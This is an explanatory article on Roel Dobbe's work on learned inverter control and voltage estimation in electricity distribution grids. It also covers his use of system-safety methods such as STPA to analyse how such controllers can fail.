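# Roel Dobbe on AI in energy systems and safe data-driven control

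## Why local electricity grids need new forms of control

Roel Dobbe is a control engineer at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. Control engineers design ways to control physical systems automatically, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. Dobbe studies what happens when algorithms that learn from data take over part of that control in infrastructure people depend on. In his doctoral thesis, he developed machine-learning methods for distribution grids, the medium- and low-voltage networks that carry electricity from substations to homes and businesses. His later work, much of it co-authored, is about how such methods can fail and how the organisations that use them should govern them.

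According to TU Delft, Dobbe earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering (2007) and a master's in systems and control (2010) there. He did his master's research at the University of California, Berkeley, where Claire Tomlin was one of his supervisors. After a period that included management consulting, he returned to Berkeley in 2013 for a doctorate under Tomlin, with Duncan Callaway of the university's Energy and Resources Group as co-adviser. From 2018 to 2020 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social consequences of AI. He wrote his thesis in a control laboratory, but has done much of his later work in Delft's faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, where he is now an assistant professor.

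### A grid for one-way flow

In the traditional power system, large power stations feed a high-voltage transmission grid, substations step the voltage down, and the distribution grid delivers the power to customers. The company that runs a distribution grid is called the grid operator. In *An Integrative Approach to Data-Driven Monitoring and Control of Electric Distribution Networks*, Dobbe (2018) describes its task as keeping the voltage at each customer's connection within limits and the supply uninterrupted. A central market, not the operator, matches supply with demand. In many countries the operator is allowed to reconfigure its network but not to trade energy.

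Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a cable, and some of it is lost along the way. As long as power flows only outward from the substation, the voltage falls steadily from the first house to the last. Engineers just have to set the voltage at the substation high enough for the last house and make the cable thick enough for the busiest hour. Operators traditionally sized their equipment for the peak load they expected over forty years or more, an approach called "fit and forget". Such a grid needs few sensors and little control beyond transformers with an adjustable ratio and banks of capacitors that support the voltage.

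The limits allow voltage to vary somewhat. *Achtergronddocument Spanningskwaliteit in Nederland* (Lin and Huang, 2026), a background document for the Dutch grid operators' association, gives the rule that applied to low-voltage connections in 2025. Over a week, 95% of the ten-minute averages must lie within 10% of the nominal 230 volts, between 207 and 253 volts, and no average may be more than 10% above or 15% below the nominal voltage. American utilities use a tighter band of 5% either side of 120 volts.

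### What solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps change

Rooftop solar breaks the assumption that power flows one way. On a sunny afternoon, when few people are at home, a street can produce more power than it uses. The excess then flows back towards the substation, and the voltage rises along the cable instead of falling. According to Netbeheer Nederland, the grid operators' association, solar installations in the Netherlands must switch themselves off above 253 volts because higher voltages can damage household appliances. The panels therefore stop producing when the sun is strongest.

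Electric cars and heat pumps add large loads that the grid's original designers did not foresee, and those loads tend to coincide. Car chargers set to wait for the same cheap hour, for example, will all start at once. Clouds can also change solar output within seconds, and these swings average out less within a single neighbourhood than across a larger area. Dobbe cites an estimate that smoothing the effect of variable solar power on frequency would take balancing capacity equal to about 8% of installed solar capacity across a whole state, but more than 80% within a local grid.

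These changes also interfere with the equipment that disconnects faulty sections, because its settings were chosen for the old direction of flow. Dobbe adds that connecting solar or wind to a sensitive part of the grid can cost three or four times as much where the operator has no monitoring to assess the effect. Operators who cannot assess it set cautious limits on how much solar power and how many electric cars they will accept.

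Local distribution grids connect 70% of Europe's renewable generation and 99% of its electricity customers, according to the EU DSO Entity (2026), the association of European grid operators. The conventional remedy is to add cables or transformers, and operators are buying many of both. European investment in distribution grids rose by 51% between 2021 and 2024, to €35.3 billion a year, and the EU's energy regulators expect it to reach €46.7 billion by 2027, according to pv magazine's *European grid investment to nearly double by 2027, says ACER* (2026).

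Voltage in the Dutch low-voltage grid is rarely out of bounds. *Spanningskwaliteit in Nederland* (Lin and Huang, 2026) reports week-long measurements at 257 randomly chosen low-voltage connections in 2025. None broke the limits on slow voltage variation, though thirteen broke some other quality limit, mostly the one on rapid fluctuations that make lamps flicker. Voltages have risen slowly over ten years, probably because of solar panels, but they remain well within the allowed range. The case for new forms of control therefore rests less on present violations than on the burden of avoiding them, in new cables and refused connections. Part of that burden does not appear in voltage statistics, because an inverter that switches off in time prevents a violation, but its owner loses the electricity.

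Dobbe describes the operator's problem with two terms from control theory. The grid lacks *observability*, meaning that the operator cannot work out what is happening in it from the available measurements. It also lacks *controllability*, because the old devices act too slowly and too coarsely for the new flows. The European Commission (2025) still lists the lack of measurement in distribution grids and their limited observability among the key challenges.

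### Steering voltage with inverters

The inverters installed with solar panels and batteries offer a possible remedy. They turn the direct current this equipment produces into the grid's alternating current, and they can quickly adjust the power they exchange with the grid. In *Regression-based Inverter Control for Decentralized Optimal Power Flow and Voltage Regulation*, Sondermeijer, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) start from the observation that these fast adjustments can keep customers' voltages within limits and reduce energy losses.

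What the inverter adjusts is mostly *reactive power*. In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current swing back and forth many times a second. Where they swing in step, all the power goes one way and does work such as heating a kettle; this is real power. Where they swing out of step, part of the power shuttles between the source and the electric and magnetic fields in cables and machines. That part, the reactive power, does no net work, but it does affect the voltage. For a stretch of cable from point $m$ to point $n$, Dobbe's thesis derives the approximation

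$$V_m^2 - V_n^2 \approx 2\,(rP + xQ),$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $P$ and $Q$ are the real and reactive power flowing towards $n$, $r$ is the cable's resistance and $x$ its reactance, the opposition that its magnetic field offers to alternating current. In high-voltage transmission lines $r$ is so small that engineers can often ignore its term. In distribution cables $r$ and $x$ can be of similar size, so real and reactive power both move the voltage.

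On a 230-volt cable with $r$ and $x$ both at 0.2 ohm, for example, a house at the end that draws 4.6 kilowatts lowers the voltage there by about 4 volts. If the house instead exports 4.6 kilowatts of solar power, $P$ changes sign and the voltage there rises to about 4 volts above the level at the start of the cable. The inverter can counter part of that rise by absorbing reactive power, which makes $Q$ positive.

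How much reactive power an inverter can absorb depends on its rating. An inverter with total capacity $\bar s$ delivering real power $p$ has $\sqrt{\bar s^2 - p^2}$ left for reactive power. Dobbe assumes in one case that inverters are 5% larger than the panels' maximum output. Even at full sun, this margin leaves reactive capacity equal to 32% of that output, because real and reactive power combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. In the example, that is roughly 1.5 kilovolt-amperes reactive, enough to offset about 1.3 of the 4 volts.

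The same equation shows why an operator learns so little from a few voltmeters. When two points have nearly equal voltage, there may be almost no power flowing between them, or solar power may be flowing backwards while reactive consumption cancels the voltage rise. The load on the cable differs between these cases, but the voltage readings are the same.

An inverter also needs a rule for when to act, and control theory has two basic kinds. A *feedback* controller measures the quantity it controls, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. For example, an inverter can measure the local voltage and absorb reactive power when the voltage is too high. A *feedforward* controller instead measures the disturbance, such as the household's consumption or the output of its panels, and compensates for the expected effect. Feedback can correct for unexpected changes, but every inverter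 on a cable affects the voltage that nearby inverters measure. When many of them correct at once, they can push the voltage back and forth, and under some conditions the swings grow. Feedforward avoids this loop because the inverter's own action does not change what it measures. However, it cannot respond to anything outside those measurements, such as a fault elsewhere or a change that the operator makes at the substation.

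### Optimal power flow

Neither kind of rule determines what all the inverters together ought to do. For that, engineers solve an *optimal power flow* problem: they calculate the device settings that best meet a goal while the grid stays within its limits. Dobbe, Sondermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Distributed Energy Services*, give a compact version for a grid with a single phase. The unknowns are the adjustable real and reactive power of each inverter, $u^p$ and $u^q$, and the calculation chooses them to minimise

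$$\alpha \sum_{(m,n)} r_{mn}\ell_{mn} \;+\; \beta \sum_{n} (y_n - y_{\text{ref}})^2 \;+\; \gamma\,(P_{01}^2 + Q_{01}^2).$$

Here $\ell_{mn}$ is the squared current in the cable between $m$ and $n$, and $y_n$ is the squared voltage at point $n$. The first sum is the energy lost as heat in the cables. The second penalises voltages that differ from a reference value, and the last term penalises power drawn from the transmission grid, which favours using locally generated power nearby. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ reflect how much the operator cares about each term, and can represent monetary costs.

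The solution must obey physics. For every cable,

$$P_{mn} - r_{mn}\ell_{mn} = \sum_{k} P_{nk} + u_n^{p} + (p_n^{c} - p_n^{g}),$$

which states that the power entering the cable, less the loss on the way, equals whatever flows on to points further down, plus the inverter's adjustment, plus the consumption $p^c$ at point $n$ minus the generation $p^g$ there. Reactive power follows the same balance, with $x$ in place of $r$. Two more equations tie the flows to voltage and current:

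$$y_m - y_n = 2(r_{mn}P_{mn} + x_{mn}Q_{mn}) - (r_{mn}^2 + x_{mn}^2)\,\ell_{mn}, \qquad \ell_{mn} = \frac{P_{mn}^2 + Q_{mn}^2}{y_m}.$$

Finally, each $y_n$ must stay between a lower and an upper bound, and each inverter must stay within its capacity, $(u^p)^2 + (u^q)^2 \le \bar s^2$.

The equation for $\ell_{mn}$ makes the problem hard because it is nonlinear, so a solver may settle on an answer that is only locally the best. A standard remedy is to replace the equals sign with "at least", which makes the problem convex, so any local optimum is also the global one. Because the objective penalizes high currents, the solution still satisfies the original equation under certain conditions. Most of this theory covers single-phase grids, but real distribution grids have three phases with unequal loads. For these, Dobbe uses a linear approximation that he developed with colleagues.

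Engineers have long used optimal power flow to plan networks and schedule power stations, but running it live on a distribution grid requires much more data and communication. A central computer needs an accurate model of how the cables connect and of their resistance and reactance. It also needs up-to-date consumption and generation figures from across the grid, and a reliable link to send each inverter its setting before conditions change. In 2018, Dobbe judged such a communication network far from practical for most distribution grids. Spreading the calculation across the inverters removes the need for a central computer, but still requires frequent messages between most points in the network. Early conversations with grid operators also convinced Dobbe that privacy might prevent them from accessing customers' live consumption data at all.

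Simple local rules need no communication, but someone has to tune them by hand for each grid, and they cannot guarantee that the voltage stays within its limits. In his thesis, Dobbe seeks a compromise between local and central control, with methods that estimate unmeasured voltages and let inverters learn to approximate the central solution from local measurements.

### The question behind the thesis

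Dobbe placed this technical programme within a broader question of how engineers can use data-driven techniques to improve critical infrastructure while safeguarding values such as safety, privacy and social justice. He conceded that a single dissertation could not fully answer this question, but it shaped what he counted as a risk. He grouped the risks by who would bear them.

Grid operators have to make new functions work alongside old equipment, and these functions bring new ways to fail, including more devices for an attacker to break into. Sophisticated control algorithms may behave in ways that engineers find counterintuitive or hard to understand, which makes it difficult to specify in advance what the algorithm must never do. Automation can also erode the expertise operators need when something breaks. When several companies design and build a system, it is difficult to establish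 who is responsible for the harm it causes.

An appendix to the thesis gives physical examples of these failure modes. Power electronics that respond quickly to a local voltage change may overcompensate and cause a drop elsewhere. A worn or tampered meter can feed false readings into a control loop. Errors in an operator's cable database carry over into every model built on it, and they matter more as solar power uses up the grid's spare capacity.

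Privacy is the most familiar worry for citizens. Smart-meter data can show when a house is empty and which appliances its occupants use. Dobbe also feared unequal treatment, because an operator that can distinguish more finely between customers can more easily serve some of them worse or shut them out. He devoted one chapter to a mathematical method for protecting the private information in messages between controllers, and a less technical one to bias in automated decisions.

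In 2018 Dobbe was mostly anticipating problems. He illustrated the dangers with fatal crashes of self-driving cars and Cambridge Analytica's use of personal profiles in election campaigns, rather than with an accident on an electricity grid.

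## How inverters can learn to control voltage locally

The main method in Dobbe's thesis, which lets inverters approximate the central solution from local measurements, is called *decentralised optimal power flow*.

### A worked example

Engineers often express voltage and power *per unit*, as fractions of a reference value. The nominal voltage is then 1 and the American upper limit is 1.05. For a house at the end of a cable, the voltage is roughly

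$$V \approx V_0 + RP + XQ,$$

where $V_0$ is the voltage at the start of the cable, and $R$ and $X$ are the cable's resistance and reactance. $P$ and $Q$ here are the real and reactive power that the house feeds into the grid, so absorbing reactive power makes $Q$ negative.

Suppose $V_0 = 1$, $R = 0.1$ and $X = 0.06$, and the solar panels export $P = 0.8$. With $Q = 0$ the voltage is 1.08, which is too high. If the inverter absorbs reactive power so that $Q = -0.6$, the voltage falls to $1 + 0.08 - 0.036 = 1.044$, which is within the limit. This takes an inverter with a capacity of $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.6^2} = 1$. If 0.8 were the panels' full output and the inverter's capacity were only 5% larger, it could absorb just 0.26, and the voltage would fall only to about 1.065 unless other inverters on the cable lowered it further.

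If $V_0$ were constant, an inverter could follow a fixed rule and absorb at least $(0.1P - 0.05)/0.06$ whenever $P$ exceeds 0.5. But $V_0$ changes with the neighbours' consumption and with what their inverters do. If it rises to 1.02, the same $Q = -0.6$ leaves the voltage at 1.064. The best setting for one inverter therefore depends on the whole grid, and a local rule can work only if local measurements are a good guide to conditions elsewhere. They often are, since neighbouring panels get the same sun.

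### From past data to local rules

The method has four steps. Engineers first collect past consumption and solar output for every point in the grid, usually from smart meters. Where a meter is missing, they can use an average profile, and they can add simulated situations, such as a street with more electric cars. A computer then solves the optimal power flow problem for each situation, which gives the best setting $u^*$ for every inverter. Next, regression finds a formula for each inverter that predicts $u^*$ from that inverter's own measurements. Finally, each inverter receives its formula and applies it to new measurements without live communication.

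Sondermeijer and colleagues gave each formula three basic inputs: the local real-power demand after subtracting solar output ($\varphi_1$), the local reactive-power consumption ($\varphi_2$) and the inverter's remaining reactive capacity ($\varphi_3$). Their squares and pairwise products bring the number of candidate terms to nine:

$$\hat u = \beta_0 + \beta_1\varphi_1 + \dots + \beta_9\varphi_9.$$

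The regression finds the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise the sum of $(u^* - \hat u)^2$ over the training situations. It starts with the three basic inputs, adds the term that most improves a score balancing accuracy against complexity, drops the least useful term, and repeats until no change improves the score enough.

Dobbe and colleagues deliberately left voltage out of the inputs. This makes the rule pure feedforward, so the inverters do not react to one another's corrections. It also avoids a training problem, because voltages recorded in the past would no longer be typical once the inverters began to act. The rule still has the drawback of feedforward, so in the worked example the inverter would keep absorbing 0.6 after $V_0$ had risen to 1.02.

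In *A hybrid approach for planning and operating active distribution grids*, Karagiannopoulos, Aristidou and Hug (2016) also solved optimal power flow problems offline and used the results to tune local controllers. They found that these controllers performed comparably to the central solution.

### Results on simulated grids

All tests of the control method were simulations. Dobbe and colleagues based a simulated 129-point grid on a real one in Arizona. The consumption and solar data, at 15-minute intervals, came from 126 homes in Austin, Texas, and were supplied by the research organisation Pecan Street. In the main test, 27 of the 53 points with consumption had solar panels, and their inverters adjusted only reactive power, to reduce energy losses and voltage deviations. The training data came from solutions to 2,500 optimal power flow problems.

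Without inverter control or traditional regulators, the voltage on the simulated day, 4 July, fell below the American lower limit in the evening, as solar output faded and consumption peaked. Sondermeijer and colleagues also tried a simple alternative in which each inverter supplies reactive power in fixed proportion to its solar output. This pushed voltages up at midday and did nothing after sunset, so the evening violation remained. The learned rules kept voltages close to nominal all day, even when solar output suddenly dropped by about 60% at 14:00. They also met the area's reactive-power demand locally, so the substation went from supplying an average of 180 kilovolt-amperes reactive to absorbing 12.

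The objective value, which combines losses and voltage deviations, was on average 0.15% worse than the central optimum and at most 1.6% worse. Sondermeijer and colleagues first reported these figures from a test on a single day, 4 July 2014, using rules trained on the remaining days of that month. The 2018 paper by Dobbe and colleagues repeats both figures, although it describes a data set covering 330 days. The figures show that local rules can come very close to the optimum in conditions like those they were trained on, but give little evidence of how the rules would perform in other seasons or on a grid that has changed.

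The learned rules broke no voltage limits in the validation runs, but this does not guarantee that they never will, because the regression only approximates the results of the central calculation, which enforces the limits. A formula can also give a reactive power setting higher than its inverter can deliver. With rules trained on just 700 situations, this happened in 0.00025% of test cases on average, and in 0.33% at the worst point. A simple cap on the setting prevents this, but no comparable cap exists for the voltage, which depends on all the inverters together.

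The regression produced very different rules for inverters in different places. One inverter's setting, at the far end of the grid, depended mostly on local reactive consumption. Another's, near the substation, followed its remaining capacity because the central solution ran it at full capacity most of the time. Dobbe and colleagues take this as an argument against giving every inverter the same standard rule.

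They also tried two other tasks. In one, 20 inverters with a capacity of 4 kilowatts each controlled real power to supply heavy loads in another part of the grid. The rules closely followed the central solution, which drew nothing from the substation whenever demand was below the combined 80 kilowatts. They assumed that the inverters' capacity was constant, so the test did not account for batteries running empty.

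The other task used a three-phase grid with 13 points, a standard test model from the engineering association IEEE. Unequal loads on the phases can make their voltages differ. The learned rules nearly eliminated a voltage difference of almost 0.1 per unit between two phases across most of the grid, though the difference grew slightly at two points. The central solution they imitated was itself based on the linear approximation for three-phase grids.

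### What local measurements can reveal

The information in the local data limits how close a local rule can come to the optimum. *Fully Decentralized Policies for Multi-Agent Systems* (Dobbe, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, 2017) treats this as a data compression problem. The optimal setting $u_i^*$ of inverter $i$ depends on the state of the whole grid, but the inverter has only its local data $x_i$. It has to reconstruct the setting from these data, much as software reconstructs a photo from a compressed file that has lost some detail.

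The relevant quantity is the *mutual information* $I(x_i; u_i^*)$, which measures how much knowing $x_i$ reduces the uncertainty about $u_i^*$. It is zero if the two are independent. For any setting $\hat u_i$ that a rule calculates from $x_i$ alone,

$$I(\hat u_i; u_i^*) \le I(x_i; u_i^*),$$

because processing data cannot add information about something else. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, turns this ceiling on information into a floor under the error. The less the local data reveal about the optimal setting, the larger the smallest achievable average error, whichever learning technique engineers use.

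Dobbe works out the case in which the local measurement and the optimal setting follow a joint normal distribution. The smallest possible mean squared error is then

$$D^* = \sigma^2(1 - \rho^2),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the optimal setting and $\rho$ its correlation with the measurement. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%. As the correlation weakens, the best rule pays less attention to the measurement and stays closer to the average setting.

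If the floor is too high, the inverter needs data from elsewhere. The theory also indicates which data to send: the set $S$ of $k$ other points that maximises

$$I(u_i^*;\, x_i, \{x_j : j \in S\}).$$

The best extra measurement for an inverter is the one that adds the most information about its optimal setting. This is not always the one most strongly correlated with that setting, since it may repeat what the inverter already measures. In a simulation on a small grid, one well-chosen extra measurement reduced the mean squared error by 29%. In the test with inverters and heavy loads in separate areas, all 20 inverters did best with a measurement from the load area, and they chose only three points in total. A few sensors and data links might therefore provide much of the benefit of a full communication network.

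Choosing the most informative measurement lowers the minimum possible error, but does not guarantee that a particular regression will reach that minimum. Dobbe measures this error as distance from the central settings, not as how much worse the grid performs, and he acknowledges that the best possible local rules might look nothing like the central solution. The general theory also does not establish whether local rules remain stable when controllers apply them repeatedly and their inputs respond to earlier actions.

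### Estimating voltages from a few sensors

The inverters do not measure whether their actions have worked, so the operator still needs a way to check the voltages. State estimation infers voltages throughout a grid from measurements and a model, but the conventional method needs at least as many measurements as unknowns, and few distribution grids have that many. In *Linear Single- and Three-Phase Voltage Forecasting and Bayesian State Estimation*, Dobbe, van Westering and colleagues (2018) instead start from a forecast and correct it with measurements from whatever sensors are available.

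A statistical model called a Gaussian process first forecasts each load, together with the uncertainty of the forecast, from information such as the time of day and the day of the week. A linear model of the grid converts these loads into expected voltage differences. When sensors deliver measurements $z$, the method updates the unmeasured values $x$:

$$\hat x = E[x] + \Sigma_{xz}\Sigma_z^{-1}(z - E[z]).$$

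$E[x]$ and $E[z]$ are the forecasts, $\Sigma_z$ describes the uncertainty at the sensors, and $\Sigma_{xz}$ describes how forecast errors at the sensors relate to errors elsewhere. Suppose the forecast voltage drop is 5 volts at a sensor and 3 volts at a nearby house. Suppose also that the error at the house is usually 0.6 times the error at the sensor. If the sensor measures a drop of 7 volts, the new estimate of the drop at the house is $3 + 0.6 \times 2 = 4.2$ volts.

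In a simulation of the 37-point IEEE test grid with nine sensors, the average error of the forecast alone reached 0.2 per unit at some points. After the update, it was at most 0.02 per unit at every point. The update helped little where the forecast was already good. On a larger test grid, with 2,518 modelled points and 612 sensors, the accuracy of the updated estimates was inconsistent.

Only this part of the thesis's technical work used field measurements. The Dutch grid operator Alliander provided data from Rijsenhout, a village near Amsterdam where it was testing a neighbourhood battery. Of the local grid's 34 household customers, 12 shared their consumption data. Instruments measured voltage at only two points, the transformer and the battery. Alliander's records did not show which phase each house was on, so the researchers had to use a single-phase model.

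Dobbe and colleagues report that the update reduced the forecast error by 60% on average and helped most when voltages deviated strongly. However, the comparison with measured voltages in Dobbe's thesis is at the battery, which was one of the two measuring points, so it provides little independent evidence about the houses in between. Alliander planned to use the method to decide where to place sensors and to monitor its cables.

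### Protecting shared data with noise

Inverters that follow a fully local rule send no messages, but those that share the calculation exchange messages over many rounds. Like smart-meter data, these messages can reveal household habits, and they can also reveal the capacity and prices a competitor can offer. In *Customized Local Differential Privacy for Multi-Agent Distributed Optimization* (2018), Dobbe, Pu and colleagues protect such data by adding random noise to each message.

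They build on *differential privacy*, a formal definition of how little an output may reveal. It requires that changing a participant's private data, within a specified range, can change the probability of any set of messages by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and in this version each participant chooses its own. If a participant adds noise of scale $\sigma$ in each of $K$ rounds, then

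$$\varepsilon = \Theta\,\frac{K}{\sigma},$$

where the sensitivity $\Theta$ is the most that the change in private data could alter the participant's answer in one round. With $\Theta = 1$, $\sigma = 5$ and ten rounds, $\varepsilon$ is 2 and the factor is about 7. With twenty rounds it is about 55.

Adding noise improves privacy but makes the joint solution worse, while running more rounds improves the solution but reveals more information. Dobbe and colleagues prove the privacy guarantee for a broad class of convex problems, but it relies on an accurate value of $\Theta$. They can bound $\Theta$ exactly in some special cases. Otherwise they estimate it by random sampling, which can miss the worst case, making the protection look stronger than it is.

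The guarantee may also be weak. Dobbe describes values of $\varepsilon$ up to 100 as reasonable in an example with a simplified optimal power flow problem. At $\varepsilon = 100$, the guarantee allows a factor of $e^{100}$, which gives a participant practically no formal protection. The example does show how the trade-off works. Because the grid can tolerate only so much noise in total, someone also has to divide it among the participants. Dobbe considers an auction, but warns that poorer households could be outbid, and suggests equal shares or a guaranteed minimum.

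### Learned grid control since 2018

Some later work uses learning to speed up the optimal power flow calculation instead of replacing it. *Learning-Accelerated ADMM for Distributed DC Optimal Power Flow* (Biagioni, Graf and colleagues, 2019) lets the parts of a grid exchange messages for four rounds, then uses a neural network to predict the calculation's final result. The ordinary calculation continues from that prediction, so it still enforces the grid's limits. The calculation finished much faster in simulations of grids with up to 2,848 points. Unlike Dobbe's method, this one needs live communication.

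Researchers have also turned to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, rather than from solved examples. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) surveys versions that build safety limits into the learning, coordinate many controllers, or check each action as the system runs. Some of these checks come with formal guarantees, which Dobbe's regression rules lacked. In mid-2025, Jin still listed scaling to large power systems, handling uncertainty, and integrating with existing infrastructure as open problems.

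## How learned control can fail, and what system safety adds

The good results for learned inverter rules came from simulated grids that resembled the training data, but a real grid changes over the years such rules would be in use. Dobbe, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and five colleagues, including Dobbe's doctoral advisers Tomlin and Callaway, examined the safety of learned control in electricity grids in *Learning to control in power systems* (2020). They drew on classifications from AI safety research and focused on four concrete safety problems. They used two case studies, one on frequency regulation and one on control of a distribution grid, to illustrate the problems and show ways to reduce them. They also gave engineers guidelines for making safety risks central to the design of learned controllers.

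Frequency regulation keeps the frequency of a grid's alternating current at its nominal value, 50 cycles a second in Europe. The frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation. Heavy rotating generators slow the fall by releasing some of their kinetic energy, an effect called inertia. Solar panels and many wind turbines connect through inverters and do not provide inertia automatically. In an earlier paper on frequency regulation, Hidalgo-Gonzalez, Dobbe and colleagues (2018) start from the observation that a grid's inertia decreases and varies over time as such sources replace rotating generators.

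### When the grid changes

Both kinds of control are exposed to *distributional shift*, a change that makes the conditions a learned system meets differ from those in its training data. In the frequency case, the change can come with the weather. Just after a sudden shortage of generation, the frequency $f$ falls at a rate of roughly

$$\left|\frac{df}{dt}\right| = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2H},$$

where $f_0$ is the nominal frequency, $\Delta P$ the shortage as a fraction of generating capacity, and $H$ the inertia in seconds. With $H = 6$, a 5% shortage lowers the frequency by about 0.2 hertz per second. With $H = 3$, on a day when inverters supply more of the power, the rate is about 0.4. A controller whose training data came only from high-inertia days then has half as much time to respond.

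In the voltage example, neighbours' new solar panels could raise the voltage at the start of the cable from 1 to 1.02. The rule that held the house at 1.044 would then let it reach 1.064, above the limit of 1.05. Every device would still work as its makers intended, and the inverter's inputs would contain no sign of a problem.

Retraining the rule would not be enough. To bring the house back to 1.05, the inverter would have to absorb about 0.83, but at this solar output it has capacity for only 0.6. Either the inverter would have to cut the solar output from 0.8 to about 0.7, at the owner's expense, or the operator would have to lower the voltage at the substation or lay a thicker cable. Even with better training data, someone would still have to decide who bears the cost.

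Faulty measurements can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) reports that many learned controllers for power systems were not robust when the researchers deliberately disturbed the measurements these controllers relied on.

### Assumptions inside a model

Dobbe had discussed the assumptions behind such failures in the last main chapter of his thesis, which covers automated decision-making in general. Following a 1996 classification of bias by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, he considers not only prejudice in training data but also *technical bias*, which designers introduce when they turn a real situation into something a computer can process, and *emerging bias*, which arises once people use the system.

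Dobbe traces technical bias to choices about measurement, the form of the model, the labels used as correct answers in training, and the objective. Most of his examples come from outside engineering. For instance, police use arrest records to predict crime, although an arrest does not prove that someone committed a crime.

The inverter rules in the same thesis involve all of these choices. Measurements at 15-minute intervals hide the faster swings that clouds cause. A formula with only local inputs can capture only part of how the best setting depends on the grid. The labels come from a model of the grid and inherit its errors. The regression minimises squared error across all training situations, so an error of a given size counts the same in a quiet hour as when the voltage is near its limit.

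Engineers cannot build a model without making such choices. Dobbe therefore asks them to track these choices openly, discuss them with people who know the field, and find out which values matter to those the system affects.

Dobbe describes emerging bias as a feedback problem. If police send more patrols to a neighbourhood, they record more crime there, and an algorithm trained on those records will recommend still more patrols. Data collected while a system is running partly reflect the system's decisions. Control engineers face this problem in *closed-loop identification*, where they model a machine while a controller is already acting on it, and Dobbe suggests that machine learning could borrow from their methods.

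The same loop can form on a grid. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) covers checks on whether power lines would overload if one component failed. A learned controller moves the grid away from the operating points that human operators used to choose, so a safety estimate based on past data may stop being valid as soon as the controller is in use. The paper's remedy is to verify with full calculations and audit a sample of situations from actual operation.

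Dobbe's inverter rules avoid a fast version of this loop because they don't use voltage as an input. A slower version is still possible. If the rules keep voltages low, the operator may approve more solar panels, until the grid no longer resembles the one in the training data.

### From components to the whole system

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) criticised AI safety research for concentrating on the internal parts of AI systems, such as the objective and the training data. He argued that this focus cannot explain how accidents happen, because it leaves out how people and organisations use the system. He took the same view in a 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks.

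His alternative is *system safety*, an engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. The chapter takes seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World*, a book by Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, and applies them to AI.

A *hazard* in Leveson's sense is a system state that will lead to an accident under worst-case environmental conditions. In the example, the overvoltage is a hazard and a damaged appliance is a possible accident. A *safety constraint* is a requirement that rules out the hazard, for example that the voltage at every connection must stay at or below 1.05. Engineers can enforce a constraint through physical design or software, and organisations can enforce it through procedures, regulation or a culture in which staff report problems. The *safety control structure* sets out who must enforce each constraint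 and what feedback they receive.

Leveson holds that reliability, whether of components or of software, is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. She traces nearly all serious accidents involving software to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The inverter in the example has the same weakness. It carries out its formula correctly, but nobody required the formula to account for the neighbours' panels.

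Leveson also doubts that probabilities are always the best way to understand risk. Dobbe applies this doubt to machine learning, where training combines many dangerous situations into a single objective without specifying them. The average error can therefore be low even when errors are large in the few hours that matter most.

Systems also tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. An operator that uses inverter control to postpone laying new cables gradually uses up its spare capacity, even if each new connection looks harmless. Leveson regards such drift as predictable, and Dobbe recommends audits, incident investigations and reporting systems to detect it.

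Dobbe illustrates the lesson on human error with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. News coverage focused on the test driver, who had been looking at a phone. American investigators also blamed the company for poor oversight and for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Control-room staff who rarely need to correct a learned controller could become complacent in the same way. Leveson advises giving operators more than one way to reach a safe state, time to act in small steps, and a chance to notice and undo mistakes.

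### Examining an inverter with STPA

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards by examining the control relations between parts of a system. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw the control structure, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about.

For the learned voltage controller, the losses could include damaged appliances, interrupted supply and lost solar income. The main hazard is voltage outside its limits. The control structure includes the operator's planners who approve new connections, the engineers who calculate the rules and the supplier that maintains the software, as well as the inverter.

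According to Dobbe, a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. The inverter rule falls short on all four. The regression fits the rule to the central solution without checking compliance with the voltage limit. The inverter's capacity restricts what it can do, the rule does not use the voltage as an input, and the rule's coefficients describe the grid as it was during training. The operator has to make up for these gaps, for instance by monitoring voltages with state estimation.

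STPA distinguishes four ways in which control can be unsafe. For the inverter, they might look like this:

| Type of unsafe control | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The inverter does not respond when neighbouring panels raise the voltage | The rule does not use voltage as an input |
| An action is unsafe | The inverter supplies reactive power when the voltage is already high | Consumption patterns have changed since training |
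| An action comes too early or too late | The operator installs new rules months after connecting new panels | No procedure links new connections to retraining |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The inverter keeps absorbing reactive power after the operator moves the house to another cable | Nobody updates the rule when the network changes |

Only some of these causes lie in the algorithm. One resulting constraint might require the operator to recalculate the rules before connecting new panels above a certain size. Another might require a separate device to reduce solar output when the measured voltage is too high, whatever the learned rule does. The automatic switch-off in Dutch solar installations already works this way.

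### How STPA compares with an older method

*Upholding Safety in Future Energy Systems* (Riemersma, Künneke and colleagues, 2020) compared STPA with an older, established method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), on a real case in the Dutch gas sector. Dobbe was not involved, although the researchers also worked at TU Delft. HAZOP starts from a detailed diagram of an installation. Experts take each quantity in the diagram, such as pressure, and ask what would happen if it were higher or lower than intended.

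The case was a compressor in the province of Flevoland that could move surplus biogas from a low-pressure grid to a higher-pressure one. Like rooftop solar, the biogas made energy flow in both directions through a network designed for one-way flow. The operator could also change the compressor's settings remotely.

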